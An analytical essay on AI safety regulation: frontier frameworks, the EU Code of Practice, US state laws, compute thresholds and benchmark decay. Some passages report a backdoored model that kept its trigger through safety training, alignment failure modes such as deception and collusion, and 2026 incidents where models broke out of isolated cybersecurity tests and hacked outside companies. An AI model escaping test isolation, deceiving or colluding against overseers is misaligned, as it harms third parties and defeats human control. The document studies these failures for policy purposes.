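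Letting people choose their own method works only if someone can measure the result before much harm is done, and a competent checker is willing to act on it. Toyota has both within a minute. American regulators had competent staff but the wrong measurement of Volkswagen's exhaust, and the officials who approved the oil companies' plans apparently didn't read them closely. New Zealand had no early measurement and too few good inspectors. In such conditions a prescriptive rule may be safer, but only if the method already has a long record, as treated timber did. Requiring everyone to use an untested method won't show whether it works if the regulator can't measure the results.

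The designs make different demands on whoever oversees them:

| Design | What is fixed | Who may depart | What a departure can teach | What the overseer must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota's standard work | The method, until a better one replaces it | Teams testing a proposed change | Whether one change improves results | Test changes quickly and protect people who report problems |
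| Performance-based rule | The result | Any firm, in its choice of method | Which methods reach the result, and at what cost | Measure the result in real use, before much harm is done |
| Management-based rule | The duty to plan and review | Any firm, through its own plan | Which hazards and remedies firms have found | Tell a sound plan from a copied one, and check that staff follow it |
| Comply or explain | A default practice and the duty to give reasons | Any company that explains itself | When the default doesn't fit | Get shareholders, or someone else with a stake, to judge the reasons |
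| Expiry date or scheduled review | The rule, until a set date | Nobody before that date, unless the rule allows it | Nothing, unless somebody has tried alternatives | Gather fresh evidence and decide on time |
| Experimentalist governance | Shared goals and measures | Local bodies that report their results | How different methods compare | Make results comparable and put pressure on those who do badly |

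## What has been codified in AI safety, and how well has it lasted?

Most AI safety codes resemble management-based rules, often with an added duty to disclose the plan. None of the main ones requires a particular alignment technique. But they contain some numbers and rely on some tests, and several of these went out of date within about two years.

### The developers' own frameworks

Developers wrote the first codes, called frontier AI safety frameworks, which set out how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks.

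Most frameworks have the same structure. The developer lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. It tests its models for them and commits to certain safeguards once a model has them. Each developer picks its own tests and safeguards and can revise them at any time. OpenAI's April 2025 framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

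### International and European standards

ISO and its sister body, the IEC, published two standards for AI in 2023. ISO/IEC 23894 is advice on managing risk, adapted from a standard for organisations of any kind. ISO/IEC 42001 is the AI counterpart of ISO 9001, and auditors certify companies against both in the same way. An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls, and a company may leave out any of them if it records why. The auditor examines the company's management system, so a certificate gives little information about how any model behaves.

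The European Union's AI Act relies on harmonised standards, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. In 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies to write standards for high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment that October. An amending law has now moved the start of the legal duties from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission had proposed a delay partly because the standards weren't ready.

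General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, come under separate rules. Until a harmonised standard for them is available, developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply.

### Europe's Code of Practice

*The GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper from the think tank interface, explains that very specific rules go out of date before they take effect, but vague ones leave companies unsure what to do. The AI Act is deliberately broad, so the Code supplies the detail. According to the European Commission, 13 independent experts led the drafting, with three rounds of consultation, more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

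Much of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI was already familiar to the industry. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compared a draft of the code with companies' own documents and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the safety measures. These passages don't prove that the companies do what they describe.

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) repeatedly requires developers to use at least the "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". A developer that only copied its competitors could therefore fail to meet this requirement.

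Somebody has to decide what the state of the art is, but Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, point out that neither the Act nor the Code explains how to do this, how to settle competing claims or when to raise expectations. If the AI Office, which oversees the rules for these models, looked only at what most large developers do, the state of the art would be no different from ordinary best practice. Eder and colleagues want the AI Office to use evidence from independent researchers as well as companies, and to accept a measure only if it is feasible, proportionate and open to outside checking.

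The Code treats alternative methods in three ways:

- A recital (an introductory passage that guides interpretation) accepts a less advanced method only if it can conclusively rule out the risk.
- Another recital covers developers who demonstrate equal or better safety by more efficient means. It recommends recognising their methods as an advance and considering them for wider use.
- For security, the Code lists specific measures but lets a developer replace most of them with others that achieve the same objectives. The developer has to justify the replacement in a report to the AI Office.

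The security provision works like "comply or explain", except that the explanation goes to a regulator. Other developers may never see it, so they could miss a better method.

Developers who sign also agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They write the criteria themselves, but for the main risks they must define measurable capability levels, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner if something such as a serious incident casts doubt on them.

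Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

### Three American states

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, made frontier AI safety frameworks a legal requirement for large developers. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), describes publishing a framework as "an industry best practice" that the major developers had already adopted voluntarily, but finds that not all developers were reporting consistently enough. Other codes have also started as common practice and later become law.

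The law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", but doesn't require it to incorporate any. The California governor's office (2025) summarised the requirement more strongly, as describing how the company "has incorporated" standards. Under the statute's wording, a developer could probably comply by explaining why it disagrees with the consensus, although no court has tested this reading.

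Once a developer publishes its framework, however, it must follow it, review it every year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation. Legal enforcement makes a developer's promises more credible, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise promising less, because a developer can break the law by missing an ambitious target that the law didn't require it to set.

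New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has much the same structure as California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, groups these two laws with one from Illinois as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Illinois added a compulsory annual audit with SB 315, which became law in July 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The framework and audit requirements take effect only in January 2028. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI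 Safety Law* (2026), considers the three states' laws similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice, since developers of the most advanced models operate in all three.

California passed a second law, SB 813, in September 2026, covering the auditors, which it calls independent verification organisations. A state agency must set criteria for designating them by January 1, 2028. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so two designated auditors could test the same model quite differently. But the agency must also align its criteria with existing auditing standards where practicable, which could make the methods more alike over time. Designated auditors will report their methods to the state every year.

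Developers don't have to hire one of these organisations. They have an incentive to do so because an audit counts as relevant evidence if somebody sues over harm caused by an AI system, though it doesn't settle the case. A developer may pay its auditor, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

### The White House accord and Congress

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers:

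- internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- a team inside the company that checks those controls
- an external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees both sets of reports

The accord carries no penalties and doesn't specify what an auditor has to test. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

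CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies that signed the accord agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. An auditor could therefore start work a month before there are agreed minimum standards to audit against. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the audit arrangements a loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance services, so she has a commercial interest in the issue.

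Congress may replace some of this. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. In November Representative Lori Trahan, one of its authors, proposed letting stronger state laws stand, making the federal law a minimum. The full text wasn't yet public, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

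The codes stood as follows in December 2026:

| Code | What it fixes | How binding it is | Room to depart | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' frameworks | Process, with tests and safeguards the developer chooses | Voluntary, unless a law enforces them | The developer decides | Whenever the developer likes |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Process | Advice | Complete | ISO reviews it about every five years |
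| ISO/IEC 42001 | Process | Voluntary, though customers may expect a certificate | Companies can omit listed controls if they record why | ISO reviews it about every five years |
| EU harmonised standards | Mainly process, for high-risk systems | Voluntary, with a presumption of compliance | Companies can prove compliance in another way | Standards bodies revise them |
| EU Code of Practice | Process, reports to the regulator, and a commitment not to proceed if risks are unacceptable | Voluntary way to show compliance with a binding law | Alternative security measures, with reasons | Developers reassess their frameworks at least yearly |
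| California SB 53 | Process and disclosure | Law | Developers choose their methods, then must follow them | Yearly framework reviews; only legislators can change the law |
| New York RAISE Act | Process and disclosure | Law, from 2027 | Much as in California | Legislators amend it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Process, disclosure and a yearly audit | Law, with audits from 2028 | None from the audit | Legislators amend it |
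| California SB 813 | Qualifications of auditors | Voluntary for developers | Auditors propose their own methods | A state agency regularly reviews the criteria |
| White House accord | Process | Voluntary | No penalty for departing | Signatories meet to develop standards |

None of these codes sets a numerical limit on risk the way an emissions rule limits nitrogen oxides. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. That definition determines which risks a framework has to cover, but the law doesn't set a maximum probability for such an incident. Regulators would struggle to enforce a maximum because nobody can yet measure the probability reliably.

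### Thresholds for training compute

Lawmakers needed a way to decide which models to regulate before anyone had tested them, and they chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. At the time, developers were making much of their progress with larger pretraining runs, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection.

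From late 2024, developers got more of their gains in other ways, such as reinforcement learning after pretraining, which rewards a model for solving problems correctly, and letting the model do more computing while it works on an answer. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally less capable model. If that is right, ranking the two models by training compute would put them in the wrong order.

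SB 53 partly adapts to this change. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but explicitly counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the law covers the model. It would not cover the model if only pretraining counted.

The law still doesn't count the computing a model does after training. If a developer lets the same model work on each problem for ten times as long, the model may become more capable while the amount of computing counted under the law stays the same. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one. If training the small model takes 2 × 10^25 operations, it seems to fall below the threshold, however many operations the large model took. A company that has trained one model above the threshold remains a frontier developer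 under the law, so the gap matters most for individual models and for companies that haven't yet trained one that large.

California's broader count seems to reflect what lawmakers learned from the new methods, and it didn't weaken the law. OpenAI released o1, which made those methods prominent, in September 2024, and SB 53 passed a year later.

The next change could take about as long. From January 2027, a California department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can act on the advice. SB 53 took almost nine months from introduction to signature. At that pace, a change recommended in January 2027 could be signed that autumn and would normally take effect in January 2028. The EU could in principle move faster, because the Commission can change its threshold without new legislation unless the Parliament or member states object.

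### A coding benchmark that lasted 18 months

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, partly to help track dangerous autonomy under its safety framework. The benchmark has 500 software problems taken from real projects and screened by human programmers. A model edits the code, and automated tests check whether it has fixed the problem. The benchmark soon became a standard measure of how well models write code.

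In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using it after an audit. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

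These two faults distort the score in opposite directions. A model that could solve every problem might score only about 84% if the faulty tests always rejected its solutions. A weaker model could score higher by remembering accepted answers. A regulator comparing the scores would conclude that the weaker model was more capable and might restrict it more tightly.

OpenAI competes with the other companies on the scoreboard, so it could have had selfish reasons for dropping the benchmark. But it published specific faults in it that others could check, and Epoch AI also rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. Dropping it was a case of learning, with little sign of weaker standards, as long as developers replace it with a harder test.

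A formal standards body would have been much slower. ISO usually takes about three years to develop a standard. If it had started writing one based on SWE-bench Verified when the benchmark came out, the standard would have been due in August 2027, 18 months after OpenAI abandoned the benchmark.

The EU Code avoids this problem by not naming benchmarks, but it still depends on them. A developer needn't give independent evaluators free access to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model qualifies only if it scores no higher than the earlier one, within a small margin, on suitable lightweight benchmarks. If both models get nearly everything right, their scores will match even if the new one is far more capable. The Code requires the benchmarks to be state of the art and the developer to look for other signs of greater risk, so matching scores on a test that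 has become too easy shouldn't be enough, but the AI Office would have to notice that the test was too easy.

### When the tasks were too short

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long skilled people need for each task in a set, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this 50% time horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In March, it corrected its statistical method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

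By May 2026, METR's tasks were too short to measure the longest time horizons reliably. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time. To estimate it, METR needs a sufficient number of tasks that the model fails. Suppose a set has only eight tasks longer than 16 hours and the model completes five. Its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 25% to 91%, so its horizon could be well below or well above their typical length.

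METR's revision was also a case of learning. METR corrected an error that had made models look more capable than they were, and told readers where the measurements stopped being reliable. But finding the limit of a test doesn't provide a better one. For example, nobody could have used this set of tasks to apply a rule that required extra safeguards above a 40-hour horizon.

Writing longer tasks helps for only a short time. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of about four months for METR's 80% horizon, a stricter version of its 50% horizon. If the 50% horizon grows equally fast, a task set that is useful up to 16 hours would need 128-hour tasks to last another year, and each person attempting one would need more than three weeks of full-time work. To last through a three-year standards process, the set would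 need tasks of about 8,200 hours, or four years of full-time work. METR could ask experts to estimate how long the tasks take instead of timing people, but the estimates would be less accurate.

Legislators face a similar problem. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative, criticised a proposal to block state AI laws for three years, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Three years would be nine doublings at a four-month doubling time, but a law doesn't have to become outdated that quickly. SB 53's duty to report serious incidents doesn't depend on any benchmark, so it should work much the same in 2029.

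### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally required the company to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't put the necessary safety measures in place. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* report that the company dropped this pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic wouldn't pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies on published safety roadmaps and reports on the risks of Anthropic's models.

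Suppose tests suggest that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards aren't ready. The old policy required Anthropic to stop, regardless of what its rivals were doing. The new one lets it continue if the race is close, and Anthropic itself judges how large its lead is. Commercial pressure to cut corners is also strongest in a close race.

Some of this could be learning. If one developer pauses and the others continue, the world may get equally dangerous models a few months later from companies that take less care. In 2023 Anthropic could hope that competitors or governments would adopt similar commitments, and by 2026 it had a better idea of whether they would. The new reports may also give outsiders more information about risks than a pledge did.

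But Anthropic already had strong rivals when it made the promise, so it could have foreseen the problem of competition. The change also did not follow direct evidence of harm like that from the POISE trial. No leading developer had tried such a long pause alone, so nobody had measured what the developer would lose or whether rivals would respond. The rewrite therefore weakened the commitment, whatever Anthropic had learned. Someone who accepts the argument about competition might still think the weaker commitment is wiser.

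The company could make this change alone because the promise was voluntary. Had it been law, a legislature would probably have needed most of a year to change it, as California did to pass SB 53, and would have had to hear objections first. That delay would have protected the pledge, though it would also have kept a useless benchmark in force. SB 53 itself offers little protection, because developers can loosen their frameworks as long as they publish their reasons.

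The EU Code is stricter. Under it, Anthropic agreed not to proceed with a model whose systemic risks it judges unacceptable, even if Anthropic has no lead over its competitors. Anthropic could still relax its definition of an acceptable risk, but it would have to explain the change in its framework and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. The AI Office could dispute whether the framework was still state of the art.

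## Should AI safety be standardised around one approach?

None of the main AI codes requires a particular alignment technique, but some people want future codes to be more specific about which safety measures developers must use. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, in an Effective Altruism Forum article written before the EU passed its AI Act, describe a plan in which experts first identify the measures that best reduce the chance of a catastrophic AI failure, and lawmakers or others then make sure that every leading developer adopts them.

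### The case for a common standard

A developer that spends two extra months testing a model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, which gives it a reason to test less next time. A common rule removes this disadvantage by making both of them test. Developers could agree on this privately, but agreements between competitors can break antitrust law. US law gives genuine standard-setting special protection, which O'Keefe and colleagues count among the advantages of setting standards.

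Countries face similar pressure. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) disputes that a country becomes more secure by dropping safety rules to win an AI race. He reports that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so any lead gained this way may be brief. If every country drops its rules, they all end up less safe. This is an argument for strong rules rather than identical ones. But if other countries can catch up within months, one country's rules won't protect it for long, which strengthens the case for international agreement.

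A common method also makes test results comparable. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt. A developer that allows one attempt will see it succeed 2% of the time, while a developer that allows 100 independent attempts will see at least one success about 87% of the time. A regulator who didn't know that the number of attempts differed could conclude that the second developer's model was far more dangerous. A standard could set the number of attempts and still let developers choose their own safeguards.

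Courts and lawmakers also need something definite to refer to. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) warns that if the US relies on lawsuits, judges and juries with no particular expertise will write the first real standards for AI developers, one case at a time. Ball opposes a single central regulator, but his warning is a good argument for written standards.

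Weaker developers may benefit most from standards, because a new company can follow a precise procedure more easily than it can work out what the leading laboratories do. A reader who had written an earlier report on AI standards agreed with O'Keefe's group that standards spread good practice, but replied that it is hard for standards to influence the leading companies, where the practices start. This limits how much standards can improve AI safety if the most dangerous models come from those companies.

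### If one failure could be irreversible

Trial and error works only if people can recover from the errors. In the earlier example of treatments A and B, trying the treatment that looked worse was worthwhile because later patients gained from the results. If a failed AI experiment could cause a permanent catastrophe, there might be no later cases to benefit. Some people conclude that all developers should use the best known precautions instead of experimenting.

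This is a strong argument against reckless experiments, but a weaker one for using a single method. Suppose ten developers can choose between two alignment techniques for very capable systems. Each technique has a 50% chance of working, independently of the other, and if it doesn't work, every developer that relies on it alone will cause a catastrophe. The total risk depends on how they use the two techniques:

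| What the developers do | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All ten use the same technique | 50% |
| Five use one technique and five use the other | 75% |
| All ten use both, and either is enough to prevent failure | 25% |

Dividing the techniques between developers is the worst choice here, because a catastrophe happens if either technique fails. Critics of standards often overlook this. Variety among banks or wineries limits the damage from one mistake, but it doesn't help when any one developer's mistake can cause a disaster. The safest choice is for every developer to use both techniques, which a common rule could require.

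Developers can also compare methods on weaker models or in isolated tests, where a failure should do little harm. The results may not hold for more capable models, and the isolation can fail, but testing this way is safer than finding out after release which method works.

### The case against choosing now

No technique has a record that would justify making it compulsory for much more capable systems. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites the International AI Safety Report 2025, which concluded that no current method could reliably prevent even plainly unsafe outputs. It also describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to misbehave whenever its instructions contained a certain trigger. Three standard safety techniques, used together, failed to eliminate the behaviour. The experiment shows that several accepted techniques can fail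 to remove the same fault, but not that models develop such faults on their own, since the researchers planted this one deliberately.

AI also changes faster than most standards. According to Ball, developers adjust their models almost weekly, so a certificate for one version may soon be weak evidence about the model in use. He would regulate the company instead, including its internal models and research practices. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that standards bodies can at least move faster than legislatures, and they would consider setting up a new body that could revise its standards very quickly. Such a body would still need evidence that a standard had stopped working. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that held workshops on standards in other industries, recommends regular checks on whether AI standards are effective, and testbeds for monitoring them.

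Another objection is that developers may write their own methods into the standard. Industry employees hold many of the seats on standards committees, as O'Keefe's group acknowledges. An engineer may honestly recommend the method her company uses because she knows it best. If the committee agrees, a rival with a different design has to start again, while her company changes nothing. Outsiders may struggle to object, because many standards cost hundreds of dollars to read.

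Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, add that many of these choices concern values rather than engineering, such as how much economic benefit would justify a small risk to public health. They think people who answer to voters should make such decisions, not an industry committee. However, Ball expects professions that feel threatened by AI to lobby a government regulator for rules that protect their work, such as a requirement that a licensed human review an AI system's output.

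### Do alignment techniques fail together?

Engineers often use several layers of protection so that one can work when another fails. This approach, called defence in depth, is valuable only if the layers fail under different conditions. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques to find out how far this was true. They considered seven conditions in which a technique might fail:

- Cost: developers can't or won't pay for safety, for example because the safe system performs worse.
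- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: early in training, models start pretending to share their developers' aims.
- Collusion: AI systems that should check one another work together against people.
- Narrow training: training on one task makes a model behave badly in others, as has happened with models trained to write insecure code.
- Judging: it isn't much easier to evaluate an answer than to produce one.
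- Generalisation: a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

Dung and Mai judged each technique by reasoning about how it works and drawing on published research. They ran no experiments and call their analysis exploratory. In outline, they reached these judgments:

| Technique | How it works | Conditions in which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training rewards the ones they prefer | Capability, deception, narrow training, judging, generalisation |
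| AI feedback | An AI rates the answers using written principles | The same five, and collusion |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which may learn to outperform it | The same six as AI feedback |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue in front of a human judge | Capability, collusion, narrow training, judging, generalisation, and possibly cost |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change activity inside a model that corresponds to concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
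| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs, and a stronger model learns from the results | Cost, generalisation, and possibly deception and collusion |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts things but has no goals of its own | Cost, and possibly capability and collusion |

The first three techniques overlap almost completely. A developer that used all three would still be vulnerable to every condition that can defeat human feedback alone. The three techniques are also the easiest to add to existing training methods, so an industry committee would probably agree on them most easily. The resulting standard could have three safeguards that give little more protection than one.

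Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous failures. If their misses are independent, only 0.1% of failures get past all three (10% × 10% × 10%). If all three miss the same failures, 10% get through. Even if they share only half of their misses, about 5% get through, roughly 50 times as many as with independent misses.

This arithmetic supports Dung and Mai's main recommendation to favour techniques that fail in different conditions from the leading ones, even if the alternatives are less reliable. If three safeguards all miss the same 10% of cases, adding a fourth that independently misses 30% cuts the share that all the safeguards miss to 3%. Improving the original three until they all miss the same 5% would cut it only to 5%.

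Dung and Mai also recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering. By their judgments, at least one of the two holds up in every condition except dangerous generalisation. But developers may adopt only the cheaper representation engineering if debate proves expensive, and nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice. Dung and Mai suggest public funding for iterated amplification and Scientist AI, because competing companies are unlikely to accept the cost. They would also keep some methods in reserve in case conditions change.

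The overlap may be smaller than the paper's table suggests, since one label can cover different problems. Human feedback stops working when a model is so capable that people can't judge its answers. AI feedback may fail when a new model is much stronger than the AI that rates it. If progress were steady, developers could face the first problem without the second. The paper is also inconsistent in places. For instance, its table treats iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but the text says both could happen.

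The comparison also leaves out monitoring and safety tests, which are a large part of what existing codes require. So although it is a good reason not to build a standard around feedback methods alone, it doesn't show how likely a developer's whole set of safeguards is to fail.

### One contractor, four developers

In August 2026, Meta said that one of its models had broken into an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test. The test should have had no internet connection, but Irregular, the contractor running it, had set it up wrongly. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* quotes Irregular as calling this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that OpenAI had a similar incident involving Irregular.

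In September, it came to light that Google's Gemini model had reached three companies' systems in May. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google confirmed Irregular had run the test. In a separate case, OpenAI's models breached the AI platform Hugging Face. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) explains that the models used a previously unknown vulnerability to get out of an isolated test.

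In one respect, the four Irregular cases are a fair example of correlated failure. The developers compete and train their models separately, but the same problem at one supplier affected them all. A regulator who counted the four companies' safety tests as four independent checks would have overestimated the protection they gave.

But the incidents are weak evidence against standards, because no code required the developers to use Irregular. They chose it themselves, much as the oil companies bought nearly identical spill plans from one firm. The breaches also didn't make one another worse, as bank failures can. Four separate contractors might have made four different mistakes. We would need to compare Irregular's error rate with those of other testing firms to know whether sharing a supplier increased the total harm.

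Sharing a supplier also made the problem easier to correct. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular notified all the affected laboratories in late July and later said it had fixed every known issue. The developers' other safeguards performed differently. Google said Gemini stopped before doing further harm, whereas Anthropic's Claude, according to ETV Bharat, carried on. The comparison is rough because the models may have faced different situations.

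Irregular is now writing a paper on best practices for secure testing. A common rule might work well here. Checking that a test is cut off from the internet is a small burden compared with the harm of breaking into a stranger's systems. It also leaves developers free to use any alignment technique.

### An international standard or a common minimum?

If every country enforced one detailed standard, nobody would learn how the alternatives performed unless the standard allowed trials of them. A single standard would remove the need to judge whether two methods were equally safe, but someone would have to make sure that certifiers everywhere were equally strict. CSET recommends studying how to choose accreditation bodies to do this. It also wants the G7 countries to discuss an AI version of the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews countries' controls on money laundering and publicly lists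 those with serious weaknesses.

That kind of pressure could discourage a country from ignoring the standard. But it couldn't stop governments from agreeing on a lenient one, and they may struggle to agree on anything stricter. Hadfield and Clark say that attempts at global standards run into trouble once they go beyond very abstract principles. Ball sees no current path to any global system, given the rivalry between the US and China.

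A common minimum needs less agreement than a single approach, and everyone could learn from the developers that go beyond it. The Basel banking rules, however, let countries be stricter than the minimum but not replace its method with another. To avoid that restriction, a minimum for AI would have to state the goal, such as preventing outsiders from stealing a model, and let each developer choose how to meet it.

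A regulator would then have to judge whether an unusual method worked. It could test security by hiring experts to try to break in. Alignment has no equally good test, and New Zealand's leaky homes show what can happen when a rule requires a result that nobody can check in time. A minimum standard would therefore work best for duties that someone can check today, such as reporting incidents, giving outside testers access and isolating dangerous tests.

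A minimum standard stops developers from drifting towards the most lenient practice only if regulators enforce it and raise it when necessary. Developers may also treat it as a target and do nothing more. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest forbidding developers to infer that a system is safe merely because they have completed a checklist. This would leave developers responsible for dangers the standard missed.

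### Competing private overseers

Hadfield and Clark propose that governments decide what results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Every company covered by the law would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. For example, a government might limit how often banks approve fraudulent transactions. One private regulator could then build AI tools that sample a bank's transactions automatically, while another used ordinary inspections. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in how governments regulate AI developers.

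Ball's version is voluntary. A private body certifies that a developer meets its standards and audits the developer every year. In return, the developer gets protection from lawsuits over harm users cause by misusing its models, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. California's SB 813 offers a weaker reward, since an audit under the bill counts only as evidence. Ball's stronger reward would attract more developers, but some victims would lose the right to sue them.

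Competition between overseers could produce useful variety. Ball imagines overseers that specialise, for example in start-ups that sell AI agents or in developers that let anyone download their models. But governments would find it hard to tell which overseer was best at preventing rare disasters. Suppose one overseer supervises three developers that each have a 1% chance of a catastrophe every year, and another supervises three that each have a 2% chance. There is a 64% chance that none of the six has a catastrophe in five years, in which case the two overseers would look equally good.

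Officials would have to compare near misses and test results instead, which they can do only if all the overseers measure them the same way. So even a market in safety methods would need some common standards.

Developers might also shop around for the most lenient overseer, as New Zealand's builders could with private certifiers. To prevent this, an earlier paper by Clark and Hadfield, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), proposes that the government set public goals every private regulator must meet, so that they compete only on cost and convenience. This works if the government can spot a regulator that saves money by overlooking problems.

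Ball relies on a harsher threat. If an overseer loses its licence for negligence, all its clients lose their legal protection, so developers have a reason to avoid careless overseers. But in his example, the government acts only after a major harm, which would be too late if the harm were irreversible. A careful developer could also lose its protection because a rival with the same overseer failed. And if one overseer supervised most of the industry, officials might hesitate to revoke its licence.

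### Could states and countries experiment?

States and countries could also try different rules and compare the results. Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments could recognise one another's tests, so that a developer tested in one place needn't be tested again elsewhere. Governments would first have to agree on which tests were equivalent, because if they accepted tests from anywhere, developers could go to the place with the easiest ones.

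Abiri's account of international competition gives some reason to fear a race towards weak rules. A large market can instead push developers towards strict rules, because following the strictest rule everywhere may be cheaper than running separate versions of a model. But if they do, nobody can learn much from the differences between state laws.

Comparing the number of AI accidents in each state is also a poor way to judge whose rules work better, because a model developed in California may cause harm in Texas. Governments could learn more by comparing the direct effects of a rule. For example, New York could check whether its shorter deadline for reporting incidents makes reports less accurate than California's, and whether getting them sooner helps officials respond.

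Ball would rather not have requirements differ from state to state. He wants private overseers to work across state lines, ideally under a federal law, so that approaches would vary by overseer rather than by state.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

An outside evaluator who works inside a laboratory could see failed tests, unreleased models and staff disagreements that never appear in a published report. In September 2026, after the run of breaches, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His proposals included embedded evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the idea and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised to do the same.

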